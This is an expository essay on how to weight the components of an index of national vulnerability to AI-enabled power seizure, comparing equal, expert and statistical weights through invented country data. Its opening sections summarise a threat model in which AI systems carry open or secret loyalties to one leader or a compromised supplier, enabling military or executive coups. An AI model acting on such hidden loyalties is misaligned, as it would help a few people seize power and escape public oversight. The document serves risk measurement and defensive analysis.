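# Weighting the Components of an Index of Vulnerability to AI-Enabled Power Seizure: Equal, Expert and Statistical Weights

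## What the index combines and what a weight does

A composite index is a single score that combines several measured quantities with no common unit. The Human Development Index, for example, combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one number for each country. Whoever builds an index has to decide how much each quantity counts towards the total, and expresses that decision as numbers called weights.

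An index of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure would estimate how easily one person or a small group could use artificial intelligence to take control of a state. It would combine scores for political institutions, relations between the government and the armed forces, the concentration of power among elites, and AI itself. Its weights are harder to choose than those of most indices because there are not yet any observed cases to check them against.

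### The event and the four components

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that every ruler, even a dictator, depends on soldiers to apply force, officials to carry out orders and a workforce to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. AI systems able to do all this work would end that dependence. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader (a "singular loyalty"), or they might appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else (a "secret loyalty"). Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

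The people best placed to use AI to seize power are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They might stage a military coup or an executive coup, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on that office. "Power seizure" covers both. Davidson and his co-authors think it could happen even in established democracies, where coups have been rare, so a ranking of countries by how democratic they are can't serve as the index.

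Each of the four components picks out something that would make such an attempt easier.

The institutional component measures whether legislatures, courts and electoral bodies can stop an executive that exceeds its powers. One possible indicator (a single measured variable inside a component) is an expert rating of how far the legislature constrains the executive. Another is how long emergency powers can run without a vote. Data for this component are plentiful. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project covers more than 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories, with the help of over 4,200 scholars and country experts, according to its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026).

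The civil-military component covers who commands the armed forces and whether they would obey an illegal order. A coup does not need many soldiers to obey. Davidson and colleagues cite the 1981 coup in Ghana, which ten soldiers carried out while the rest of the army did not stop them. An index might record how many officers must approve a deployment inside the country and whether the units around the capital answer to more than one command.

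The natural indicators for the elite component are the share of national wealth that the richest hold and the share of the country's AI computing power that the largest company controls. The AI component covers how much of the work of the state and the army AI systems already do, and on whose terms. Its indicators might be the share of government casework that AI systems handle or the share of military AI that comes from a single supplier. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy such systems from several independent providers, since one compromised supplier could otherwise compromise the whole force.

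The components overlap. Military AI from a single supplier could equally be counted under civil-military relations, and other researchers have divided the field differently. In *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, Snell, Mohamed and colleagues built a pilot index of 27 countries with five components: economic inequality, the information environment, elite defection, state capacity and polarization. None of the five covers the army, and they note that the pilot does not yet cover AI inside the executive branch. Their subject is the slower erosion of democracy, which explains part of the difference.

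### The weighted sum

Before anyone can add a wealth share to an expert rating, both need a common scale. Each raw value v becomes 100 × (v − a) / (b − a), where a is the least vulnerable level on that indicator and b the most vulnerable, so that every score runs from 0 to 100 and a higher score always means more vulnerable. A component's score is the average of its indicators. The index is then

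S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

where x₁ to x₄ are a country's scores on the institutional, civil-military, elite and AI components, and w₁ to w₄ are the stated weights, the numbers that multiply them. No weight is negative and the four sum to 1, which keeps S between 0 and 100 as well.

Five invented countries will serve as a running example. Their scores describe no real state.

| Invented country | Institutional | Civil-military | Elite | AI | S with equal weights |
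|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 85 | 80 | 80 | 95 | 85 |
| A | 80 | 75 | 70 | 15 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 55 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 15 | 20 | 30 | 90 | 38.75 |
| E | 10 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 13.75 |

The last column gives each component a weight of 0.25, which makes S a plain average. D is vulnerable on every component and E on almost none. Country A has weak institutions, an unreliable army and a narrow elite, but little AI in its government or its forces. Country B is a well-ordered state that has handed much of its work to AI. With equal weights, A scores more than 21 points higher than B on vulnerability. Someone who thinks that advanced AI can undermine sound institutions from within will find that order wrong, and can reverse it only by changing the weights.

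### A ratio of weights is an exchange rate

With weights of 0.4 for institutions and 0.2 for each of the other components, Country A now scores 64. If its institutions improve and their score falls by 10 points, S drops by 0.4 × 10 = 4. The AI score would have to rise by 20 points to bring S back to 64, since 0.2 × 20 = 4. In general, a rise of (w₁/w₄) × d points on component 4 offsets a fall of d points on component 1. The ratio of the two weights is the rate at which one kind of vulnerability offsets the other in the index.

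Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, show that the weights in any weighted sum act as exchange rates between its components. They conclude that this conflicts with how people who build indices usually pick weights, which is by asking how important each component is. Someone can hold that institutions matter more than AI without having any scale in mind, but an exchange rate is meaningless until the units are fixed.

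Their example is an imaginary sustainability index in which one percentage point of protected species trades against 100 million euros of GDP. If the index used GDP per head instead, the same trade-off might be one percentage point against 100 euros. The ratio of the weights would fall from 100,000,000 to 100 even though views about the importance of species and income had not changed.

A common 0 to 100 scale does not remove the difficulty, because the effect of a weight now depends on the end points a and b, as it did on the units. Take a civil-military component with a weight of 0.25 and one indicator, an expert rating of the army's loyalty from 0 to 10. If the end points are 0 and 10, one rating point moves the component score by 10 points and S by 2.5. If the builders instead use the lowest and highest ratings they find, say 3 and 8, one rating point moves the component score by 20 points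 and S by 5. The stated weight is still 0.25, but a one-point change in loyalty now offsets twice as much change in the other components. An expert who was asked only "how important is the army?" had no say in which end points the index uses.

Index builders who want weights to reflect the exchange rates the formula implies have to ask judges for those rates directly. Munda and Nardo describe the trade-off method for doing this. The index builder shows a judge two countries that differ on only two components, then adjusts one score until the judge considers them equally vulnerable. If the judge considers a country with 60 on institutions and 40 on AI as vulnerable as one with 50 and 60, then 10 points of institutions equal 20 points of AI, and w₁ is twice w₄. Three such judgements, together with the rule that the weights sum to 1, determine all four weights. Munda and Nardo concede that this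 is much harder than collecting opinions about importance, and they suspect that this is why index builders rarely do it.

Kovacic's *Weighting methods*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists two meanings of a weight, relative importance and trade-off. In a weighted sum, the arithmetic supports only the trade-off meaning.

### What a constant rate assumes

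In a weighted sum, the exchange rate between two components is the same for every country. Ten points on the AI component offset the same number of civil-military points whether a country's army is loyal or close to mutiny, and whatever its other two scores are. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual in the field, calls this condition preference independence and describes it as very strong.

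Davidson and colleagues argue that their risk factors reinforce one another. A company head with exclusive access to the best systems can more easily plant secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and those loyalties are most dangerous once the army depends on AI. If so, a point of AI vulnerability should count for more where the other scores are already high, and four constant weights cannot reproduce that.

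A constant rate also lets a high score on one component make up for low scores on others. In the OECD's example, scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 have the same equally weighted average as four scores of 6. Geometric aggregation, which multiplies the four scores together and takes the fourth root, gives about 2.14 for the uneven set and 6 for the even one. In the pilot index by Snell and colleagues, where a high score means a safer country, New Zealand ranks 10th of 27 on the simple average but 19th on the geometric one because its polarization score is relatively weak.

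The weighted sum is nonetheless by far the most common form, and it lets a reader see at once what each component added to a country's total. Most disagreement about weights is over which weights to use in the sum.

### Weights that nobody chose

Builders sometimes try to avoid choosing weights by averaging every indicator they have, but this still weights each component by the number of indicators it contains. Suppose the invented index has 20 institutional indicators, 5 civil-military, 10 elite and 5 AI. Averaging all 40 gives the institutional component a weight of 20/40, or 0.5, the elite component 0.25, and the other two 0.125 each. Country A rises from 60 to 68.75 and country B falls from 38.75 to 28.75, so the gap between them nearly doubles. Institutions get half the weight, though nobody has argued that they should, because political scientists have spent decades measuring them.

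Nested weights are a problem for any index that mixes old and new subjects. Snell and colleagues collected 88 general indicators of democratic health and 29 specific to AI. A single average over all 117 would have given the AI-specific indicators just under a quarter of the total weight. They instead average their five drivers, so a driver with many indicators counts no more than one with few.

Averaging indicators within each component before combining the components moves the inequality in weights from components to indicators. If each of the four hypothetical components has a weight of 0.25, each of the 20 institutional indicators carries 0.0125 of the index and each of the 5 AI indicators carries 0.05. An error in an AI indicator therefore shifts the index four times as much as an equal error in an institutional one, and the AI indicators are likely to be the newest and least tested.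 The two-stage method is still better, because the component weights are at least ones that somebody chose and can defend. It also makes the placing of borderline indicators matter, since moving military AI to another component changes its own weight and the weights of the indicators already there.

Missing data can also make the nested weights differ between countries. Snell and colleagues count an indicator only where a country has a figure for it. If a country lacks figures for half of a component's indicators, each remaining indicator counts double for that country. Its score then doesn't measure quite the same thing as the score of a country with complete data, even though the stated weights are the same.

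### Why nobody can fit the weights to outcomes

Given a record of past events, an analyst would normally estimate the weights by regression. The analyst would collect component scores for many countries over many years, record whether the event followed, and find the weights that best predict those outcomes. If states with disloyal armies had suffered the event far more often than otherwise similar states, the civil-military component would get a large weight.

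Such records are outcome data, and none exist for AI-enabled power seizure. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three of their risk factors depended on AI much more capable than the systems that existed then. In any table of past years, the outcome would be "no" for every country. A regression fits those outcomes perfectly by ignoring the scores and predicting "no" each time, and the fit is the same whether the index uses equal weights or puts 0.97 on AI. Ordinary coups have left a long record, with more than 200 successes between 1950 and 2010, but whether they can substitute for data on AI-enabled power seizure is a separate question.

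Waiting for data on actual power seizures would defeat the index's purpose. Snell and colleagues argue that a transition to authoritarian rule may be harder to reverse with AI than in earlier eras, so a warning is useful only before the transition. The drawback of setting the weights this early is that there will be no failed predictions from which to tell that they are bad.

So the weights need some other justification. The OECD holds that they are "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them, and asks index builders to make the whole process transparent. There are three main positions. Advocates of equal weights give every component the same stated weight, as in the Human Development Index, because they see no defensible reason to favor one over another. Advocates of expert weights ask people who study coups, armies and AI to judge how much each component should count,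 and turn the answers into numbers. Advocates of statistical weights, an approach Kovacic illustrates with the Social Progress Index, derive them from how the components' scores rise and fall together across countries.

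## The case for equal weights

Defenders of equal weights argue that the choice of weights usually makes little difference to the scores, and that attempts to improve on equal weights often make the scores worse. The first claim goes back to Wilks (1938), who considered in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* how to weight correlated variables when there is no outcome for the weighted sum to predict. The builders of this index face a very similar problem.

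Wilks proved that, under common conditions, almost any two weighted sums of the same variables correlate highly. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies the theorem to selection from the top of a ranked list, as in hiring, and concludes that the weights don't matter there because changing them hardly alters the rank order. If the same held for countries, the choice between equal, expert and statistical weights would matter little.

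### Why two weighted sums agree

Suppose an index has k variables, all standardized (rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and every pair of them has the same correlation r. Two builders choose different weights, a₁ to aₖ and b₁ to bₖ, and each set adds up to 1. The correlation between their two indices is then

[r + (1 − r)Σaᵢbᵢ] / √{[r + (1 − r)Σaᵢ²] × [r + (1 − r)Σbᵢ²]}

When there are many variables, each weight is small, and the products of the weights add up to very little. With equal weights, Σaᵢ² is only 1/k. As k grows, r increasingly dominates the numerator and denominator, and the correlation approaches 1. This happens because both indices fully retain what the variables have in common, while the parts specific to each variable largely cancel out.

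Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even when X and Y are uncorrelated. The same calculation gives 0.96 for four variables that correlate with each other at 0.5, if one index builder doubles the weights of the first two and another doubles the weights of the last two. Forty variables treated the same way give 0.99. Forty uncorrelated variables would still give 0.80, so adding variables doesn't bring the two indices closer together unless the variables are correlated.

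### Tests against known outcomes

Two indices can agree and both be wrong, but Dawes, a psychologist, also had evidence on accuracy. Researchers had found that a linear model of a judge's predictions usually predicts better than the judge. Dawes first thought this was because the model keeps the judge's expertise and drops the effects of headaches and boredom, but admits in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that this was a mistake. To test the explanation, a research assistant built 10,000 models for each data set, replacing the judges' weights with random ones and keeping only the right sign for each variable. On average, the random weights did about as well as the weights drawn from the judges.

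In one data set, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to judge which of 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic and which neurotic. In another, students at Illinois and at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 Illinois graduate students from 10 variables, such as aptitude scores and ratings by peers. A third compared an Oregon admissions committee's records on applicants with the ratings faculty later gave 111 of them. In a laboratory experiment, people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and grayness.

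The figures below, from the 1979 article, are correlations between prediction and outcome. "Regression" means weights fitted to some cases and tested on others. "Best weights" are the ones that fit the whole sample most closely.

| Outcome | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
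| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of an ellipse | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges and the models of judges in every row. They were bound to beat the average random model, because the average of many random models is an equal-weight model, and an average of valid predictors does better than those predictors do on average. Their advantage over regression in three rows is more surprising. Regression fits its weights partly to chance features of the sample, and Dawes thinks it needs at least 15 or 20 cases per variable before it does better than equal weights. The Illinois data had nine cases per variable, while the patient data had 78, and regression did clearly better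 on the patient data.

This evidence is narrower than its five rows make it look. The two Illinois rows use the same students and the same variables, so they contain only one comparison between equal weights and regression. The admissions committee's 0.19 comes from 23 of the 111 students. The experimenters computed the value of an ellipse as ij + jk + ik, a formula that treats its three dimensions alike, so equal weights were almost certain to do well.

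The formula for the ellipses contains only products, yet a plain sum correlated with it at 0.97. This is mildly reassuring about using a weighted sum if, as Davidson and colleagues argue, the risk factors for AI-enabled coups reinforce one another.

Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and scoring variables but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did. On this view, an index builder should ask specialists to score courts and armies, but not how to combine the scores.

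### Wainer's theorem and its correction

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) set out to prove that equal weights predict almost as well as even the true best weights. His equal-weights theorem takes k uncorrelated predictors and one outcome, all standardized, and assumes that the true regression coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Giving every predictor a coefficient of 0.5 should reduce the share of the outcome's variance explained by less than k/96, on average.

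In Wainer's proof, using 0.5 in place of a true coefficient β loses (β − 0.5)² of the variance, and the losses add up when the predictors are uncorrelated. Wainer integrated this squared error over the interval and got 1/96 per predictor. But the interval is 0.5 wide, so the integral must be divided by 0.5 to get the average loss, which is 1/48 per predictor. With four predictors, the expected loss is about 8 percent of the variance, rather than the 4 percent given by Wainer's bound. Laughlin published a correction to the theorem in 1978, and Wainer returned to the subject in the same journal that year. Laughlin (1979) says in *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression* that Wainer had by then tempered his view of equal weights.

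Doubling the bound would still leave a modest loss. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, found a more serious fault. The theorem's premises cannot all be true for more than three predictors. Uncorrelated predictors explain a share of the variance equal to the sum of their squared coefficients. Under Wainer's assumptions the squared coefficients average about 0.27, so four predictors would explain 108 percent of the outcome's variance, which is impossible. The theorem therefore cannot apply to an index with four components.

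Rozeboom offers a more general result in its place. The squared correlation between a weighted sum and the equally weighted sum of the same variables is roughly

1 / [1 + ν²(1 − α)]

Here ν measures how uneven the weights are and equals their standard deviation divided by their mean. The other term, α, measures the variables' internal consistency, and it rises with both their number and their average correlation. If one variable has a weight of 0.7, three others have weights of 0.1 each, and the average correlation among the four is 0.4, the formula gives a correlation of 0.88 between the weighted index and the equal-weight index. With twenty variables, equally uneven weights and the same average correlation, it gives 0.96.

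This supports a weaker version of Wainer's view. Rozeboom thinks that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort", provided the variables are fairly numerous and reasonably alike. A committee debating whether to weight the army at 0.25 or 0.27 is probably wasting its time, though whether to weight AI at 0.25 or 0.7 may be worth debating.

### Elections and worst cases

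Andreas Graefe later tested equal weights on forecasts of US elections. He took nine established models, most of them with weights estimated by regression on a small number of past elections, and made the weights equal. Across the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, this reduced forecast error by 4 percent on average, according to the abstract quoted in Gelman's blog post *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. An equal-weight model that used all the variables had 29 percent less error than the most accurate regression model. The extra variables seem to have reduced the error more than the equal weights did.

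Gelman, a statistician, suggests a compromise in which builders of an index start by assuming that the weights are close to one another, then adjust them to fit the data. Laughlin had already developed a method of this kind in 1979. There are no outcomes for AI-enabled power seizure that could be used to adjust the weights, so a builder who accepts that starting assumption is left with weights centered on equality and some uncertainty around them.

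Lau (2026), in *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes*, gives an argument that doesn't need outcome data. Economists often want to know how a policy affects something they can't observe directly, such as wealth. They average its effects on things they can observe, such as whether people own goats, cows or televisions, but each of these effects may differ from the effect on wealth by an unknown amount. Lau looks for the weights that minimize the largest possible error, which statisticians call a minimax choice.

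The expected squared error is the sum of sampling noise and squared bias. If the analyst assumes only that the squares of the unknown misstatements add up to no more than B², the worst squared bias is B² × Σwᵢ², which equal weights minimize. Lau illustrates this with two measures whose estimates correlate at 0.3, one with five times the standard deviation of the other. When B is zero, the more precise measure should get all the weight. The noisier measure should get 0.34 of the weight when B equals its standard deviation, and 0.47 when B is three times its standard deviation. As B grows without limit, both weights approach one half.

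For someone weighting the causes of an event that has never happened, B, the limit on misstatement, is arguably very large. However, the result depends on how the misstatements are limited. If each measure can be off by as much as B independently of the others, then all of them can be off by B in the same direction. The worst bias is then B under any weights that sum to 1, so equal weights have no advantage. Lau also allows for an analyst who trusts some measures less than others, in which case the best weights are generally unequal. The argument therefore applies to a builder who is equally uncertain about all four components, and few people who study coups would say they are equally uncertain about armies and AI.

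### Four components, one unlike the rest

The theorems require many variables that correlate positively with one another and relate to the outcome in a known direction. Dawes's results also depend on someone having chosen the right variables. The index of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure meets most of these conditions poorly.

The index's political components probably correlate, since states with weak courts often have unreliable armies as well. The AI component may correlate only weakly with the others, or even negatively, because rich, well-governed states can afford to hand work to AI early.

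Wilks's result depends a good deal on how the components correlate. One index might weight all four components equally, while another gives AI half the weight and divides the other half equally among the three political components. If all four components correlate with one another at 0.6, the two indices correlate at 0.98. If the political components still correlate at 0.6 but AI is uncorrelated with them, the correlation between the indices drops to 0.88. If AI correlates with each of them at −0.3, it drops to 0.78. Rozeboom warns of this case, in which the variables fall into separate groups and some choices of weights change the scores far more than the average choice would.

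Two indices can also correlate highly and still disagree about which of two countries is more vulnerable. In the five invented countries, the political components correlate with one another above 0.98 and with AI at no more than 0.23. The equal-weight index and the index that puts half the weight on AI still correlate at 0.91. But moving from the first to the second lowers the score of country A, which has weak institutions and little AI, from 60 to 45. Country B, a well-ordered state with a lot of AI, rises from 38.75 to about 56 and so ranks above A.

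The sign of AI's effect is a harder problem. Each of Dawes's random models had the right signs, and Wainer says nobody should use a predictor whose direction they don't know. If AI systems handle a higher share of government casework, that might mean fewer officials remain who could refuse an order, but it might also mean auditors have AI systems that can spot an illegal one. The sign is easier to determine for the share of military AI that comes from a single supplier, because a compromised supplier would be dangerous.

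Giving a component the wrong sign harms an index much more than giving it the wrong weight. If four uncorrelated components matter equally but one of them reduces vulnerability, an index that counts all four as increasing it correlates with true vulnerability at only 0.50, compared with 0.87 for an index that omits that component. Wainer would thus advise building the AI component from indicators like the supplier share and dropping the ambiguous ones before debating how much weight AI should get.

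Dawes and Wainer standardize every variable first, so their equal weights are equal per standard deviation. On the index's scale of 0 to 100, components can still differ in spread. In the invented example, the AI scores vary about 1.6 times as much as the elite scores. Equal stated weights on that scale are therefore not quite the weights that did so well in Dawes's table. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) notes that Wilks proposed a method with a different aim, which is to give every variable an equal share of the total's variance.

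Finally, Dawes and Graefe could compare their predictions with what happened. Dawes also recommends adding up the plausible predictors when the outcome can't be measured, as when choosing students for their eventual "professional self-actualization". But his confidence in that advice comes from predicting grades and diagnoses, which could be measured. When critics objected that other outcomes or other judges might give different results, he replied that they had had 25 years to produce an example and had failed. Neither side can produce an example for AI-enabled power seizure, because there are no observed outcomes to compare predictions with.

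### Splitting a component

Critics of equal weights also say that they involve a hidden judgement, because they depend on how the builder has divided the subject. Suppose the builder splits the institutional component into one for legislatures and courts and another for elections, and each gets the score that the whole had before. There are now five components, each with a weight of 0.2. The share of the index given to institutions rises from 0.25 to 0.4, so A's score rises and B's falls, although nobody has learned anything new about any country.

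Merging components moves the scores the other way. Here are the two invented countries under four divisions, all of them equally weighted:

| Components | Weight on AI | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five: institutional split in two | 0.20 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Four: as before | 0.25 | 60.0 | 38.75 |
| Three: civil-military and elite merged | 0.33 | 55.8 | 43.3 |
| Two: politics and AI | 0.50 | 45.0 | 55.8 |

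The last division reverses the order of A and B, yet an analyst who noticed that the three political components rise and fall almost together could reasonably treat them as one. An instruction to use equal weights is therefore incomplete until someone has justified the list of components. That requires explaining why each one deserves as much weight as any other, which equal weighting was supposed to make unnecessary.

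Defenders of equal weights can accept all this and still argue that one visible judgement is better than several hidden ones. With free weights, a builder who wants B above A can keep adjusting the weights until B ranks higher, then defend them as expert opinion. With equal weights, the same builder has to merge three components into one, which any reader can see and dispute. Governments that dislike their scores also have less to bargain over, because they can lobby to have a component removed but not to have its weight cut from 0.25 to 0.18.

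Equal weights helped settle a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet and civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries. According to Dawes, the researchers Hammond and Adelman had policymakers name what mattered to them: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The city council and the other parties accepted the bullet that scored highest.

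The splitting problem also arose here, because the two risks were almost perfectly correlated across bullets. Equal weights on the three dimensions in effect gave harm two thirds of the total and stopping power one third. The parties still accepted the result, which suggests that a simple procedure can settle a dispute even when its weights are debatable.

Denver's choice was also easier than ranking countries. Dawes points out that only eight bullets were in serious contention, because some other bullet matched or beat each of the rest on both stopping power and harm, and that any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. The council needed only one acceptable winner, while an index has to rank every country, including pairs like A and B where each is worse on something. For those pairs, the division into components can decide the order. Equal weights can resist manipulation only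 if the builders publish the list of components, with their reasons for it, before they see any country's scores.

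## The case for expert weights: budget allocation and pairwise comparison

Coup specialists know things that a table of country scores doesn't contain. In the five invented countries, the institutional, civil-military and elite scores move together so closely that no calculation could show which matters most, but a specialist can reason about it. One might argue that the army deserves more weight than the courts because plotters who control the troops around the capital can ignore a vote in the legislature. Another might reply that legislatures and courts decide who commands those troops. Equal weights take no account of either causal argument.

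Expert weights also make someone answerable for the value judgement that every set of weights contains. If a published index records a named scholar's reasons for giving AI 40 points out of 100, a critic can dispute those reasons or point out that the scholar advises an AI supplier. The OECD counts this as an advantage of asking experts, since their involvement can make an index more legitimate and start a discussion about policy.

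Dawes's results count against expert weights, because equal weights predicted better than models of the judges in every comparison. Advocates of expert weights can fairly answer that Dawes inferred the judges' weights from their predictions and never asked them to state and defend weights, but this only shows that stated weights might do better. The experts' knowledge is also incomplete. People who study coups know how human soldiers behave, and people who build AI systems know how those systems fail, but nobody has observed a seizure of power that combined soldiers and AI systems.

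### Budget allocation

In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the components. The OECD describes four phases. The builders choose the experts, the experts allocate their points, and the builders average the allocations to get the weights. The builders can then repeat the exercise until the experts converge.

The choice of experts probably matters most. The OECD wants the weights set by people who know the whole subject and not just one indicator, such as biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists for a biodiversity index. By that standard, an engineer who knows only military AI is too specialized, and so is a scholar who knows only constitutional courts. People who know all four components are rare. Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) listed the lack of expertise spanning both AI development and the areas at risk as a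 limit of expert elicitation. A realistic panel would consist of specialists whom the builders have briefed on the other three components.

The OECD adds that the right "experts" for the top level of some indices are ordinary voters, as in a sustainable development index, where weighing the economy against the environment is a political choice. This applies to only part of the vulnerability index. Voters have no special insight into how far a disloyal army raises the chance of a takeover, but they have a better claim to decide whether a brief military takeover should count as heavily as a permanent one.

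Allocating the points is easy with four components and gets harder as the list grows, because every point added to one component has to come from another. The OECD expects inconsistent answers when there are more than 10 indicators. *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre (d'Hombres, 2019), recommends the method for up to 8 or 10. With more than four, d'Hombres would let experts ignore the total of 100 and rescale their numbers afterwards. Builders should also vary the order of the components, so that the same one doesn't always come first.

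Averaging looks mechanical, but builders don't always stop there. For the 2019 Cultural and Creative Cities Monitor, 17 experts from the European Commission, universities and international organizations worked in three groups:

| Part of the index | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural vibrancy | 40 | 50 | 40 | 43.3 | 40 |
| Creative economy | 35 | 30 | 40 | 35.0 | 40 |
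| Enabling environment | 25 | 20 | 20 | 21.7 | 20 |

The creative economy's final weight was five points above the average the groups gave it, although only one group had given it as many as 40. There may have been a good reason for the change. Because the group budgets are public, readers can at least see the change and ask about it.

Averaging can also hide disagreement among experts. Forty-two experts from ten countries, most of them from UN agencies and universities, set weights for the Multidimensional Poverty Assessment Tool. Their average budgets were close to equal weights in four of the tool's components. But the experts from China held very different views from those in India and elsewhere on ten of its subcomponents. d'Hombres notes that the panel had no real sampling frame, meaning a list of all qualified experts from which to select members. A panel with more Chinese members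 would have produced different weights. A later section covers how to represent such disagreement.

### When experts reward urgency

The best-known fault of budget allocation is that experts tend to give more points to whatever they think governments are neglecting. The OECD's example is an expert who puts extra weight on ozone emissions because too little has been done about them, and experts weighting an index of AI risk may be tempted to do the same.

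Suppose an expert first gives institutions 30 points, civil-military relations 30, elites 15 and AI 25. Country A scores 60.75, and country B, which has a lot of AI, scores 37.5. The expert then reads several alarming reports about unregulated military AI and changes the budget to 20, 20, 10 and 50. A now scores 45.5 and B scores 55, so B ranks as more vulnerable.

Raising the weight is reasonable if the expert learned something from the reports about how AI could help a plotter. It is a mistake if the expert learned only that many governments are careless with AI, because the countries' AI scores already reflect that carelessness and a higher weight would count it twice. The higher weight would also apply to every country, including the careful ones.

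### Pairwise comparison

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks experts to compare components two at a time. For each pair, the expert says which component is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more, and even numbers are for judgements in between. AHP treats the numbers as ratios, so a 3 means that one component is three times as important as the other.

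Here are the answers of one invented expert. Each cell shows how many times as important the row's component is as the column's.

| | Institutional | Civil-military | Elite | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Civil-military | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Elite | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| AI | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The expert gave only the six numbers above the diagonal. The diagonal compares each component with itself, and the cells below it are reciprocals of those above. For example, if institutions are four times as important as AI, then AI is a quarter as important as institutions.

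The method for turning the table into weights starts from an imaginary expert who has exact weights in mind and answers every question with the exact ratio of the two weights. The entry in row i and column j is then wᵢ/wⱼ. Multiplying each entry in row i by the weight of its column gives wᵢ, so with four components the products add up to 4wᵢ. In matrix notation, Aw = 4w.

Real answers are rarely so exact. AHP therefore uses the weights w that satisfy Aw = λw, where λ is the largest number for which this is possible. w is called an eigenvector of the matrix, and λ is its eigenvalue. For the invented expert, the weights are 0.36 for institutions, 0.38 for civil-military relations, 0.16 for elites and 0.10 for AI, and λ is 4.046. A shortcut in d'Hombres's slides, which takes the geometric mean of each row, gives the same weights except for 0.37 on civil-military relations. With the eigenvector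 weights, A scores about 70 and B about 27.

The amount by which λ exceeds 4 measures how far the answers contradict one another. This expert's answers are slightly inconsistent. The expert rated institutions as important as the army and four times as important as AI, which implies that the army is also four times as important as AI, but the expert said three. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), where n is the number of components, here 0.046/3, or about 0.015. Saaty's consistency ratio divides this by the average index of matrices filled in at random, which is 0.90 for four components, giving 0.017. The usual limit is 0.1, though some analysts accept 0.2.

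If the expert instead says that AI is three times as important as the army, the entry for civil-military against AI changes from 3 to 1/3, and its reciprocal from 1/3 to 3. The answers now contradict each other, because they rate the army equal to institutions, institutions far above AI, and AI above the army. λ rises to 5.04 and the consistency ratio to 0.38. The weights become 0.37, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.22, so changing one of the six answers has more than doubled the weight on AI.

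Three well-chosen comparisons are enough to fix four weights. The other three make the weights less sensitive to a single error and make it possible to detect one. People often make inconsistent comparisons. When 20 scientists at the Joint Research Centre compared the eight indicators of a technology index, their consistency ratios ranged from 0.011 to 0.455. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had groups of law students apply AHP to legal questions and discarded 12 of the 20 sets of answers for invalid or inconsistent criteria.

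Discarding an expert whose own pairwise comparisons contradict one another is a poor solution, because it favors people who remember their earlier answers or work out the later ones from them. Showing the expert the answers that form a circle and asking which one to change takes a few minutes and keeps whatever the expert knows.

### Consistent experts can be wrong

The consistency ratio measures how well an expert's answers agree with each other, so a low ratio doesn't show that the answers are right. If the first invented expert reversed every answer, making AI four times as important as institutions, for example, the ratio would stay the same, because swapping the rows and columns of a matrix leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. But the weights would become 0.13, 0.12, 0.28 and 0.47, and country A's score would fall to 46 while country B's rose to 55.

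Both experts pass the test easily, yet at least one of them is badly mistaken about which country is more vulnerable. The ratio can't show whose answers are wrong, because it measures only how consistent each expert's answers are with one another. Testing whether the answers are correct requires some record of what happened, and a later section considers what could serve as that record.

The answers can come from a formula instead of an expert. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) fills in AHP matrices with one that measures distances between sets of data, which guarantees consistency.

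### The numbers behind the words

Saaty's scale counts "moderately more important" as three times as important, but the words don't imply that number, and another scale would turn the same words into different weights. If "moderately" meant 1.7 times and "extremely" meant 3 times, the square roots of Saaty's values, the same opinions from the first invented expert would give weights of 0.31, 0.32, 0.21 and 0.16, and AI's weight would rise by more than half.

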